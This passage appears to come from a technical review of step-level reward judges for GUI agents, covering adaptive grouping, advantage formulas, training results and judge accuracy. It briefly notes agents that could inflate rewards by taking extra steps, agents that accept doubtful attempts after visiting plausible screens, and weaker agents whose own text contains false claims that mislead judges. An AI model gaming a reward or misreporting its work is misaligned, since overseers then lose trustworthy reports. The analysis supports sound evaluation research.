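*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the subgoals from what the agent did. At each step, the agent writes a short note about what it intends to do. A model reads the task and these notes, but not the screenshots, and divides the attempt into groups of consecutive steps with the same purpose. Trajectory 4, for example, might become "look in the Edit menu", "open the autosave setting" and "set the interval". An agent that used the keyboard shortcut would have different groups.

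For each group, the model then writes a reference that describes the state the task requires, the details to check and a good way to get there. With this reference and the group's screenshots, it gives each action two labels. One is for execution, and the other is for how much the action contributed to the subgoal. This is the distinction between correct execution and useful purpose from the previous section. The judge can now use later actions in the group as evidence of the purpose. A fixed table converts the labels into a score:

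| Contribution | Completed | Partial | Failed | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Useful and efficient | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Useful but inefficient | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Exploratory | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Redundant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model also gives each group two labels, for whether it achieved its subgoal and whether the subgoal helped with the task, and converts them to a score with the same table. After scoring every group, it reviews the labels against the whole attempt. In one example, an agent failed to turn on Chrome's "Do Not Track" setting. The groups that opened the settings and the privacy section still counted as useful. The model changed a later group's label to redundant because the agent had already found that the setting wasn't there.

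An action's final score is its own score multiplied by its group's score. In trajectory 4, closing the wrong menu might score 0.8 for being useful and efficient, but belong to an exploratory group that scored 0.4. The action's final score would then be 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If the group had scored 0.8, the final score would be 0.64.

Multiplication prevents an agent from earning a high score for carrying out a pointless plan well. It also makes a step's score depend on how the steps are grouped and how the judge marks each group. If all four steps of trajectory 2 form one group and the judge marks it as failed, all of them get 0, including the three correct ones. If the judge marks that group as partly successful, the first two steps could each get 0.32. If those two steps form their own successful group, each could get 0.64.

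The judge's instructions allow an agent to depart from the preferred process. But a correct but laborious method, such as filling spreadsheet cells one at a time, still counts as inefficient. If both the action and its group get that label, the score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, a little over half of what an efficient method would receive.

The judge still requires knowledge of the software. Shang and colleagues examined 63 of its errors and attributed 26 to missing knowledge of the application. In one case, the judge treated Chrome's password manager as the place to find cookie settings. A mistake like this will make the judge's written reference wrong, and later screens may not correct it.

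### What grouping and multiplication contribute

To test the design, Shang and colleagues changed one part at a time and compared the resulting scores with human labels for key actions. Scores were converted to verdicts with a cut-off of 0.4:

| Version | Good actions approved (%) | Bad actions rejected (%) | Agreement with human labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed windows of five screenshots | 97.2 | 47.2 | 73.7 |
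| Whole attempt as one group | 98.4 | 49.7 | 75.7 |
| Adaptive groups | 87.8 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Adaptive groups, formed with screenshots | 85.1 | 75.2 | 80.4 |
| Adaptive groups, no final review | 90.7 | 67.1 | 79.7 |
| Adaptive groups, scores summed | 97.2 | 53.5 | 76.9 |

Adaptive groups made the judge stricter than a single group did. According to Wan and colleagues, the benchmark has 346 labelled actions, so the judge caught about 40 more bad actions and wrongly rejected about 19 more good ones. The overall gain of 5.6 points is probably more than chance. The 2.0-point difference between one group and fixed windows is only about seven actions, and forming the groups without screenshots gained only about three.

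The comparison between multiplying and adding is harder to interpret. The product of two scores between 0 and 1 is never higher than their average, so a cut-off of 0.4 is much stricter for products. Scores of 0.8 and 0.4 have a product of 0.32, which counts as bad, but their sum (1.2) and average (0.6) both count as good. Shang and colleagues don't mention choosing a new cut-off for sums. If they kept the old one, adding would make more actions of both kinds count as good, which is what the table shows. With a higher cut-off, adding might work as well as multiplying.

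The cut-off could also affect the comparison of groupings, since a version that tends to give higher scores will look too lenient. Choosing the best cut-off for each version on separate data would be fairer. It would also be more relevant to training, which uses the scores themselves without a cut-off, so it matters more whether better actions reliably get higher scores.

### Keeping the training from waiting for the judge

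Scoring finished attempts can slow training. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, the agent completed 92.3 attempts an hour without step scores. When each new attempt had to wait for the judge to score the previous one, the rate fell to 60.3. Scoring in the background while the next attempt ran raised it to 87.9.

Some of the work can start before the attempt ends. SeekJudge writes its timeline while the environment carries out the agent's next actions, so only the final judgment has to wait until the end. This reduced the average overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction. StainFlow can look for entities during the attempt in the same way. ADMIRE's text comparison is fast enough not to need this scheduling. It increased the time for a pass of training from about 167 to 188 seconds, while a GPT-4o judge that scored every step increased it to 388.

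## Combining step scores with task success

Tasks in finished software often come with a script that checks whether the agent succeeded, as in *OSWorld*. The script can read a stored setting that no screenshot shows, so its result is worth keeping even when a judge scores every step. Requests to build a website have no such script, and Step-GRPO trains on step scores alone. For agents that operate software, researchers have combined step scores and task success in several ways. The method determines whether a good step in a failed attempt is rewarded, and how much the judge's scores influence training when every attempt fails.

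### Adding a step term to the outcome advantage

StainFlow calculates one advantage for the trajectory and another for the step, then adds them. Shang and colleagues use the same formula with the scores from their adaptive groups:

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R} + \alpha\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_P}{\sigma_P}$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 if trajectory $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $r_{i,t}$ is the judge's score for step $t$. The mean $\mu_R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$ cover all trajectories for the task, while $\mu_P$ and $\sigma_P$ cover every step of those trajectories. Both papers set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.5 and add a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

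Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean outcome is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every step of a failed attempt starts at −0.58. If the judge scores one of these steps 1.5 standard deviations above the average step, the step term adds 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, for a total of +0.17. Training then makes this action more likely even though the attempt failed. Such a score needn't be rare. If a judge gave only two different scores and about 31% of steps got the higher one, that score would be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

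The judge's power to reverse the outcome depends on how hard the task is:

| Successes in 8 attempts | Outcome term in a failed attempt | Step score needed to turn it positive | Outcome term in a successful attempt | Step score needed to turn it negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | 0.76 SD above average | +2.65 | 5.29 SD below average |
| 2 | −0.58 | 1.15 SD above | +1.73 | 3.46 SD below |
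| 4 | −1.00 | 2.00 SD above | +1.00 | 2.00 SD below |
| 6 | −1.73 | 3.46 SD above | +0.58 | 1.15 SD below |

On hard tasks, the judge mostly gives credit for good steps in failed attempts, while on easy tasks it mostly penalizes bad steps in successful ones. This is sensible, since most of the data on hard tasks comes from failed attempts.

Step scores can help even when they don't change the sign of a step's total. In the autosave group, two of four attempts succeed, so the outcome terms are +1 and −1. Suppose the judge scores the correct steps 0.6 standard deviations above average and the click on Cancel 1.4 below, and these scores are added at half weight. The correct steps then get +1.3 in trajectory 1 and −0.7 in trajectory 2, while Cancel gets −1.7. With the outcome reward alone, the terms for the shared correct steps summed to zero. Now they sum to +0.6, so training on this single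 group reinforces those steps.

### Adding the average step score to the trajectory's reward

SeekJudge uses its step scores more cautiously. Wan and colleagues average them over the $N_i$ steps of a trajectory and add twice the average to a score for the whole trajectory:

$$R_i = S_i^{\text{traj}} + \frac{2}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i} S_{i,k}^{\text{step}}$$

GRPO standardises $R_i$ as usual and gives every step of a trajectory the same advantage. The step scores can therefore raise one trajectory's advantage above another's, but a good click and a bad one in the same trajectory get equal credit.

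Trajectories 1 and 4 both succeed, but the detour in trajectory 4 lowers its bonus. Suppose the judge classes opening the options dialog as a correct decision (0.10), clicking OK as a milestone (0.15) and the two steps between them as neutral. Trajectory 1 then gets a bonus of 2 × 0.25 / 4 = 0.125. Trajectory 4 has the same total score, because closing the wrong menu cancels the penalty for opening it, but dividing by six steps instead of four reduces the bonus to 0.083.

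Averaging has the opposite effect on failures. One wrong action among otherwise neutral steps lowers the reward by 0.075 in a four-step attempt, but by only 0.025 in a twelve-step attempt. Wan and colleagues averaged the step scores so that an agent couldn't raise its reward by taking more steps. They set the weight of 2 before training and tried no other value.

The judge also produces the trajectory score. It rates the attempt from 0 to 100 on several scales, such as how much of the goal the agent completed and how reliable the evidence of success is. A small statistical model converts five of these ratings into one number. The reward does not include the verdict of the task's script during training, but the scripts influenced it indirectly. Wan and colleagues fitted the statistical model to about 1,000 of the untrained agents' attempts, which the scripts had labelled as successes or failures.

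### Separate rules for success and failure

ADMIRE gives milestone scores by different rules in successful and failed attempts, then adds them to the outcome reward before standardising. Taken as a plain sum, the reward for a correctly formatted action is

$$r_{i,t} = R_i + \lambda_0\gamma^{E} m_{i,t}, \qquad A_{i,t} = \frac{r_{i,t} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is the milestone score, $E$ counts the epochs of training, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ cover all steps in the group. Zheng and colleagues set $\lambda_0$ to 0.3 and $\gamma$ to 0.99, so the milestones gradually lose weight. An invalid action also incurs a penalty.

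In the autosave example, the correct steps had higher milestone scores in the failed attempt (trajectory 2, 1.2) than in the successful one (trajectory 1, 0.9). Adding the outcome reward reverses this order. At the start of training, each step of trajectory 1 gets 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.27, the correct steps of trajectory 2 get 0.36, and the click on Cancel gets 0.225. If these two attempts were the whole group, the advantages would be +1.00, −0.92 and −1.21, respectively. Training would still discourage the correct steps of trajectory 2 almost as strongly as the mistake.

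The milestones thus have little influence when a group contains both successes and failures. Their main use is in groups without a success.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

The group-in-group method of Feng and colleagues needs no judge. It replaces the judged step score with the discounted reward that followed the action, and compares it only with other actions from the same state:

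$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R} + \omega\,\frac{D_{i,t} - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}, \qquad D_{i,t} = \sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t} r_{i,k}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the reward from the environment, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ cover only the steps that started from state $s$, and $\omega$ is a weight. In the autosave group, all attempts start from the open document, and trajectory 4 returns to it after closing the wrong menu. Three attempts reach the dialog with the value 5 entered. With a discount of 5% per step, and counting only the first action of trajectory 3, the step terms before weighting are:

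| State | Trajectory and action | Discounted reward | Step term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 1: opens the options dialog | 0.86 | +0.88 |
| Document | 2: opens the options dialog | 0 | −1.22 |
| Document | 3: opens a wrong menu | 0 | −1.22 |
| Document | 4: opens a wrong menu | 0.77 | +0.68 |
| Document | 4: opens the options dialog | 0.86 | +0.88 |
| Dialog, 5 entered | 1: clicks OK | 1 | +0.71 |
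| Dialog, 5 entered | 2: clicks Cancel | 0 | −1.41 |
| Dialog, 5 entered | 4: clicks OK | 1 | +0.71 |

Comparing the actions taken in the dialog isolates the mistake that mattered. When the agent is in the document, opening the options dialog averages +0.18 and opening a wrong menu averages −0.27, so the method also favours the direct route there. A judge with perfect knowledge of the program would score the two actions further apart, but this calculation avoids the risk of a judge misreading a screenshot.

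Screenshots make it harder to decide whether two states are the same. Two screenshots of the same document will differ if they show a clock at different times, so an exact match would treat them as different states. A looser match might treat two documents as the same even though only one has autosave turned on.

### When every attempt fails

When all attempts in a group fail, the outcome term is zero for every step. In StainFlow's formula, only the step term remains:

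$$A_{i,t} = \alpha\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_P}{\sigma_P}$$

The step that scored 1.5 standard deviations above average now gets +0.75, compared with +0.17 when two attempts succeeded. The agent can still learn from this group, but only from the judge's scores. Suppose all eight attempts select John Appleseed instead of John Smith, and the judge gives its highest scores to confirming the deletion. Training will make the agent more likely to confirm it, and the group has no successful attempt to offset that effect.

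| Method | Can steps in one attempt get different advantages? | Source of the verdict on success | Signal when all attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| StainFlow, adaptive groups | Yes | Script | Step scores, multiplied by α |
| SeekJudge | No | Judge | Judge's scores for trajectories and steps |
| ADMIRE | Yes | Script | Milestone scores |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes | Environment | None, if only success earns a reward |

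The weight's effect depends on whether it is applied before or after standardising. StainFlow multiplies by $\alpha$ after standardising, so a group without successes has advantages with a standard deviation of 0.5. ADMIRE multiplies before standardising. If all attempts fail and all actions have a valid format, every reward contains the same factor $\lambda_0\gamma^E$, and dividing by $\sigma$ removes it. Gradually reducing the weight therefore doesn't weaken the milestones in the groups where they have the most influence. This may be one reason why Zheng and colleagues found no loss when they kept the weight constant.

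ADMIRE's rule for failed attempts can also reward the wrong step. Suppose a group contains only trajectory 2, with its four steps, and trajectory 3, which reaches no milestone in 20 steps. The correct steps of trajectory 2 get an advantage of +2.47. The click on Cancel gets +1.38 even though it hit no milestone, because it shares in the base reward for the three milestones the attempt had reached. Still, the base reward seems useful overall, since removing it caused the largest drop in the paper's tests of the reward's components.

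Step scores also determine the advantages when every attempt in a group succeeds. StainFlow's formula then gives a negative advantage to any step with a below-average score, even if the step was necessary. This can help remove detours if the judge recognises them.

### Training on desktop applications

Shang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on tasks from three *OSWorld* applications, with eight attempts per task. They used the formula with the added step term for both their own scores and SeekJudge's. The figures are average success rates over three runs:

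| Training | Chrome (%) | Impress (%) | Calc (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 32.1 | 7.6 | 22.6 |
| GRPO with outcome reward | 37.0 | 41.6 | 12.8 | 30.4 |
| + SeekJudge's step scores | 38.3 | 41.1 | 14.9 | 31.4 |
| + adaptive-group step scores | 43.4 | 43.3 | 17.0 | 34.5 |

Training on success alone produced 7.8 of the 11.9 points gained, and the adaptive-group scores added the other 4.1. SeekJudge's scores added only 1.0, so the benefit seems to depend on the judge as well as the formula. Adaptive groups helped most in Chrome, while in Impress they added only 1.7 points over training on success alone.

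The untrained model's score is also averaged over three runs, so the runs are probably repeated evaluations, which don't capture the variation between training runs. Shang and colleagues also don't say whether they kept the training and test tasks separate. If the tasks overlap, part of each gain comes from practice on the test tasks, although this applies to all three trained agents.

The paper also gives a single-run result for each agent, with overall success of 40.6% for adaptive groups and 35.7% for the outcome reward. For every agent and application, the single run scored higher than the three-run average. It may have been the best of the three, so the averages are safer to use.

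### Training on phone tasks

Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, on AndroidWorld. Their comparison included step rewards from GUI-Critic-R1, which judges single actions, and OS-Themis, which uses several model roles to select and check milestones. They also tested ADMIRE's milestones, but scored each step 1 if it reached a milestone and 0 otherwise, without ADMIRE's separate rules for successful and failed attempts.

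| Training | Success with the smaller judge (%) | Success with the larger judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | – |
| Outcome reward only | 54.3 | – |
| + GUI-Critic-R1, which has its own judge | 56.0 | – |
| + ADMIRE's milestones, scored 1 or 0 | 56.9 | 57.8 |
| + OS-Themis | 58.6 | 60.3 |
| + StainFlow | 60.3 | 62.3 |

The smaller judge has 9 billion parameters and the larger one has 27 billion. With the larger judge, StainFlow beat the outcome reward by 8.0 points, or about nine of the 116 tasks, but beat OS-Themis by only about two tasks. The agent also needed fewer steps, averaging 18.4 compared with 21.0 after outcome-only training.

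All seven agents trained with step rewards beat the one trained on success alone. This is encouraging, but all seven were compared with the same single run, and if that run was unlucky, every step reward would look better than it is. The training and test tasks also came from the same templates, with different random details, so the results show progress only on familiar kinds of task.

Hao and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 for $\alpha$, the weight of the step term, and 0.5 worked best. The quality of the step scores also mattered. With the smaller judge, using only the stains, without key steps, reduced success from 60.3% to 56.0%, just 1.7 points above success with the outcome reward.

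Zheng and colleagues tested ADMIRE's full method with two smaller agents. They also tested a process reward from GPT-4o, which scored every step. MobileMiniWob++ is a set of 92 short web tasks inside a phone app, which the agents hadn't trained on:

| Agent and reward | AndroidWorld (%) | MobileMiniWob++ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, no training | 18.1 | 52.1 |
| 3B, outcome | 26.7 | 55.6 |
| 3B, GPT-4o step scores | 27.5 | 54.3 |
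| 3B, ADMIRE | 31.0 | 57.6 |
| 7B, no training | 32.8 | 57.6 |
| 7B, outcome | 39.7 | 51.1 |
| 7B, GPT-4o step scores | 36.2 | 58.8 |
| 7B, ADMIRE | 44.0 | 61.1 |

On AndroidWorld, each agent completed five more tasks when trained with ADMIRE than with the outcome reward. The paper marks ADMIRE's results as statistically significant, but if the tasks are independent, a five-task difference between two single evaluations is less than one standard error. The results on unfamiliar web tasks are more interesting. Outcome training lowered the 7B agent's success rate by 6.5 points, while ADMIRE raised it by 3.5.

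Zheng and colleagues emphasise that ADMIRE doubled the success rate of outcome-reward training on AndroidWorld's hard tasks, from 9.5% to 19.0%. These percentages fit a set of 21 tasks, so the agent solved four instead of two. For outcome training, the results by difficulty add up to 42 solved tasks, but the overall success rate of 39.7% on 116 tasks implies 46, so the two sets of figures may come from different runs.

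Better evidence comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop that the agent reads as text. ADMIRE beat the outcome reward there when the agent was trained with GRPO (57.0% against 50.0%) and with two related algorithms (63.3% against 57.0%, and 78.1% against 71.9%). A gain of six or seven points with all three algorithms is harder to attribute to one lucky run. But these experiments don't test how well the method handles screenshots.

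### Replacing the script with a judge

Wan and colleagues asked whether a judge could replace the script entirely. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B separately on Chrome, Impress and operating-system tasks from *OSWorld*, which gave six comparisons. Scripts measured success on both the training tasks and a separate set of test tasks.

Agents trained with SeekJudge had a success rate 3.3 percentage points higher on test tasks than agents trained with the scripts' verdicts, but about 7.5 points lower on the training tasks. Script-trained agents have an advantage on the training tasks because success is measured by the same reward they trained on. They may also have learned solutions that didn't carry over to other tasks, since each application had only 12 to 24 training tasks. Wan and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

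SeekJudge's 3.3-point lead over the scripts has a reported standard error of 1.15, so the lead is 2.9 standard errors. But the noise estimate comes from only three pairs of repeated runs, and with so little data a difference needs to be about 3.2 standard errors to meet the usual 5% threshold. The lead also varied widely, from 8.4 points for UI-TARS in Impress to −2.5 for Qwen3-VL on operating-system tasks. Calculating the standard error from this variation gives about 1.6. SeekJudge probably matched the scripts, but it is less certain that it beat them.

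For UI-TARS in Impress, Wan and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the reward:

| Reward | Training success (%) | Test success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Script, pass or fail | 43.0 | 30.4 |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 21.1 | 35.9 |
| SeekJudge, graded trajectory score | 24.3 | 33.6 |
| SeekJudge, graded score and step scores | 30.1 | 38.8 |

The full reward beat the script by 8.4 points, and SeekJudge's pass-or-fail verdict accounts for 5.5 of them. Adding step scores to the graded trajectory score raised test success by 5.2 points, but the combination beat the pass-or-fail verdict by only 2.9 points. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so it is still uncertain how much the step scores contribute.

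SeekJudge might have had an unfair advantage because the statistical model that produced the trajectory score was fitted to data from these applications. Wan and colleagues checked this in the same setting with a version fitted to other benchmarks. Test success was 36.5%, still 6.1 percentage points higher than with the script.

### Does each step need its own advantage?

In another experiment, Wan and colleagues gave each step its own reward by adding its score to the trajectory's reward:

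$$R_{i,k} = R_i + 2S_{i,k}^{\text{step}}$$

They then standardised these rewards over all steps in the group. Compared with the version in which all steps share one advantage, test success changed as follows:

| Agent | Chrome | Impress | Operating-system tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | −1.7 | +1.5 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.9 | −4.6 | +10.3 |

The average change is −1.6 points, which is within the noise. The two ten-point changes are much larger than the paper's noise estimate, but one is a gain and the other a loss. The operating-system test has only 12 tasks, so ten points is little more than one task per evaluation.

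This experiment doesn't rule out StainFlow's formula, which standardises the step scores separately and so keeps their weight relative to the outcome fixed. The formula tested here gives the step scores less weight the more the trajectory scores in a group differ. It also counts each step score twice, once directly and once through the average in $R_i$.

The gains of Shang and colleagues also don't show that each step needs its own advantage. They compared their step scores with no step scores, but not with the same scores averaged over the trajectory, so the gains could come from ranking whole attempts better. For websites, the comparison between Step-GRPO and outcome GRPO did use the same scores, but the 2.9-point difference was also within the noise. Separate advantages are still plausible, but there is little direct evidence that they help.

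### The cost of scoring

Step scores also have to be worth the time they take to compute. Wan and colleagues cut the average round of interaction from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds by running part of SeekJudge's work during the attempt. The judge runs while the agent's GPUs would otherwise be idle, waiting for a virtual machine to open a menu or load a page. The reduction was largest in Chrome, where a round went from 61.0 to 46.6 seconds.

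A separate server handles the scheduling. The training program sends it each screenshot and action as soon as it is available, in any order, and the server sorts them and determines what it can process. The training program therefore doesn't have to pause between steps to keep the data in order.

The text timeline also keeps SeekJudge's input short. At 52 screenshots, its largest single request is about 12,000 tokens, while CUAJudge, which reads many screenshots together, needs about 80,000. Wan and colleagues estimate that CUAJudge would fill a 128,000-token context window at about 90 screenshots, and SeekJudge would at about 700.

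Scoring takes time that could go into more attempts. At the speeds that Shang and colleagues measured, outcome GRPO could run 53% more attempts in the same time than training that waits for the judge. Those extra attempts might remove part of the 4.1-point gain from adaptive groups. When scoring runs in the background, the difference falls to 5%, but that figure excludes the hardware needed to run the judge, which has 27 billion parameters, almost four times as many as the agent.

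## How accurate the step scores are

Step scores are useful only if they are usually right. Researchers check this by comparing a judge's scores with people's. For websites, people accepted about nine in ten or more of the judge's scores. For single actions, judges miss many mistakes and mark many correct steps as wrong, but these tests are much harder.

### Checking the website scores

Lu and colleagues had people check the scores that WebGen-Agent gave to websites built by four coding models. The annotators saw each score with the screenshot or the record of the interface test, decided whether it was accurate, and supplied the correct score if it wasn't.

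| Coding model | Model that gave the scores | Screenshot scores judged correct (%) | Interface-test scores judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 93.6 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 93.9 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.6 | 89.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 94.8 | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 95.5 | 92.2 |

The wrong screenshot scores were probably close to the right ones. The paper gives a "standard error" of 0.20 to 0.26 points for them, which seems to be the root-mean-square difference from the human score. If 6.4% of scores are off by one point, the root-mean-square difference is √0.064 = 0.25, which matches the figure for Claude-4-Sonnet. The interface-test scores contain some larger errors. For Qwen3-Coder-30B the difference is 0.44, but one-point errors alone would give only 0.29. The reported figure would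 fit if about four in ten wrong scores were off by two points and the rest by one.

Step-GRPO adds the two scores, so an error in either one can make the reward wrong. If the errors were independent, about 14% of tested steps with DeepSeek-V3's websites would have at least one wrong score.

The real error rate could be higher, because the annotators saw the score before they judged it. The difference between a 3 and a 4 for appearance is partly a matter of taste, and an annotator who would have given a page a 4 may still accept a 3. Asking people to grade the pages without seeing the judge's score would avoid this bias.

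For the interface tests, the annotators checked whether the grade fitted the record of the GUI agent's actions. That check doesn't establish whether the website worked. If the GUI agent clicked beside a working booking button and nothing happened, the annotators could reasonably call a low grade correct because it fitted the record.

The check also didn't include websites from the 7B model that Lu and colleagues trained. The four coding models are much stronger, and their finished sites nearly always start. Weaker models may produce half-broken pages that are harder to grade. The paper doesn't report how often the annotators considered each grade correct. If most pages deserved a 4, a judge that always gave a 4 would look accurate but be useless for GRPO, which learns only from differences between scores.

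### Key actions in desktop software

CUARewardBench tests judges on actions that agents took in *OSWorld*. Shang and colleagues say it covers ten categories of desktop software and seven agents. Its annotators marked only key actions, 346 in total, as good or bad. The published percentages imply that 182 were good and 164 were bad, so a judge that approved every action would be right 53% of the time.

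The results depend heavily on the prompt. The benchmark offers two, taken from the earlier projects OpenCUA and SEAgent:

| Judge | Good actions approved (%) | Bad actions rejected (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenCUA prompt | 92.3 | 61.6 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5, SEAgent prompt | 64.8 | 86.0 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, OpenCUA prompt | 95.1 | 36.6 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SEAgent prompt | 69.8 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
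| Qwen3.6-27B, adaptive groups | 87.8 | 73.9 | 81.3 |

GPT-5 is slightly more accurate overall with the first prompt, but it accepts 63 of the 164 bad actions (38%). With the second, it accepts only 23 bad actions but rejects 64 good ones. Training a policy on the first set of scores would often reward mistakes, while training on the second would often discourage correct actions.

With the adaptive groups of Shang and colleagues, the same Qwen model scored 10.5 points higher than with the better of its two prompts. Most of that gain came from approving more good actions, since the share of bad actions the model rejected rose by only 1.9 points. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better with either prompt.

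### Every step of difficult attempts

Most steps in a real attempt aren't key actions, and most are correct. Wan and colleagues' CUAStepBench comes closer to these conditions because people labelled every step the agents took. It contains 278 attempts with 5,634 steps in 177 applications on phones, desktop computers and the web. About 500 of the steps are wrong. A step counts as wrong only if it harms the final result or a later step uses its wrong result.

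To select difficult attempts, Wan and colleagues ran SeekJudge with large models on a pool of candidates and kept those where its confidence in either success or failure was low. This removed cases that were easy for SeekJudge, but also those it got wrong with high confidence, so the selection could make SeekJudge look better or worse than it is.

One annotator checked every label twice. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then flagged 51 labels as suspicious, and two annotators reviewed them. They corrected 12 and removed seven attempts on which they still disagreed after discussion.

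For this benchmark, precision is the share of steps marked wrong that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the judge finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The last two columns follow from these percentages if exactly 500 steps are wrong:

| Judge | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 | Wrong steps found | Correct steps marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.0-Flash | 48.7 | 43.0 | 45.7 | 215 | 226 |
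| Adaptive groups, Qwen3.6-27B | 30.6 | 57.2 | 39.9 | 286 | 649 |
| SeekJudge-9B | 44.5 | 33.1 | 38.0 | 166 | 206 |
| CUAJudge, GPT-5-mini | 49.5 | 30.6 | 37.9 | 153 | 156 |
| CUAJudge, Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7 | 12.6 | 21.2 | 63 | 31 |

The first judge has the best reported F1, but it misses 285 of the 500 wrong steps, and more than half of the steps it flags as wrong are correct. The adaptive-group judge finds 286 wrong steps but also flags about 650 correct ones, so about seven in ten of the steps it flags are correct.

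This precision is low mainly because mistakes are rare. The judge wrongly rejected 650 of about 5,134 correct steps, or 12.7%. On CUARewardBench, the same method wrongly rejected 12.2% of the good actions, but nearly half of all actions there were bad, so 84.1% of its rejections were right. If CUAStepBench had the same mix of good and bad steps, the judge's precision would rise from 30.6% to about 80% without any improvement in the judge. An agent in training usually takes far more acceptable steps than harmful ones, so the judge's precision during training would be closer to 30.6%.

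Some of the false alarms may also arise because the benchmark and the adaptive-group method define mistakes differently. The benchmark accepts a detour that the agent recovers from, but the method deliberately gives such steps low scores. If Shang and colleagues used the same cut-off of 0.4 as on CUARewardBench, many of these steps would count as wrong. A developer may want detours to earn a lower reward, even if the benchmark treats the low score as an error. SeekJudge has an advantage here because Wan and colleagues followed the benchmark's rule when they chose which of SeekJudge's nine classes count as errors.

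An independent expert judged whether each of the 278 attempts had succeeded, using the same instructions, screenshots and actions as the judges, and agreed with the final labels on 225 of them (80.9%). Wan and colleagues report no such comparison for single steps, so we don't know how close to 100 a careful person's F1 would be.

### Why websites and actions can't be compared directly

The 94% for screenshots and the F1 of 45.7 for actions are different measures, so they don't show that website scores are twice as accurate. A judge that called every step in CUAStepBench correct would have an accuracy of about 91%, roughly the same as the best judge in the table, but its recall and F1 would be zero because it would miss every wrong step. Nobody has measured how well WebGen-Agent's VLM finds the few pages that have a serious fault.

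The human labels also differ. Lu and colleagues asked people to confirm or correct a score they had already seen, while CUAStepBench's annotators labelled the steps themselves. The attempts differ too, since Wan and colleagues chose ones that were hard to judge, whereas the website attempts came from ordinary runs.

The harder cases in CUAStepBench make SeekJudge-9B's scores for whole attempts less able to separate successes from failures. A successful attempt gets a higher score than a failed one in about 81% of random pairs on CUAStepBench, compared with 94% and 92% on two other benchmarks, where Wan and colleagues didn't select the cases. These percentages are the area under the ROC curve, a measure that needs no cut-off. But the pairs usually come from different tasks, while GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so even this measure doesn't directly show how useful a judge is for training.

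Still, there is good reason to expect higher accuracy for websites, because a screenshot contains nearly everything needed to judge how a page looks. By contrast, whether a click was useful often depends on other screens, how the program works and what the agent does next.

### When the evidence is there but the judge misses it

Wan and colleagues found that other screenshots from the same attempt can mislead a judge even when it also sees the decisive one. Adding them lowered precision but slightly raised recall, so the judge became more willing to accept an attempt. A likely danger in training is that the judge will accept a doubtful attempt because the agent visited many plausible screens.

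The experiment used only one small judge, CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B, and stronger models seem to make better use of several screenshots. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, compared judges that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On attempts by an agent that also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a judge that saw only the last screenshot was 73.8% accurate, while one that saw the last 15 was 83.7% accurate. A judge needs to be given the relevant screenshots and to recognise them, so the number of images isn't the only problem.

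Even a single screen can contain enough detail to confuse a judge. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that correctly moved a note called "shy_king_copy.md" to another folder. The original folder still contained "final_shy_king_copy.md", and a judge that read the screenshots confused the two names and marked the attempt as a failure.

The agent's own account can also mislead a judge. When Cui and colleagues added the agent's text to the screenshots, the judge's accuracy rose by 1.0 point for the Claude agent but fell by 1.4 points for the much weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B. They suspect that the weaker agent's text contained more false claims. Each change amounts to only four or five of 361 tasks, so the differences could be due to chance.

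### When the evidence isn't on the screen

Dai and colleagues give a simple example of hidden state. A user asks for two photos, and the agent presses the shutter button twice. The screenshots show the camera's view each time, but they may not show how many photos the phone saved, in which case a person couldn't tell from them either. The gallery would show the number, but the agent never opened it. The saved booking on the hotel website and the stored autosave interval are also hidden state.

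A larger judge won't solve this, because the information isn't in its input. The judge can only infer it from how the program usually behaves. That inference will be right most of the time, which may be why such errors are easy to overlook in an average.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

A judge can also see exactly what the agent did and still apply the wrong standard. For example, it might mark the agent's use of a keyboard shortcut to reach the autosave setting as a mistake.

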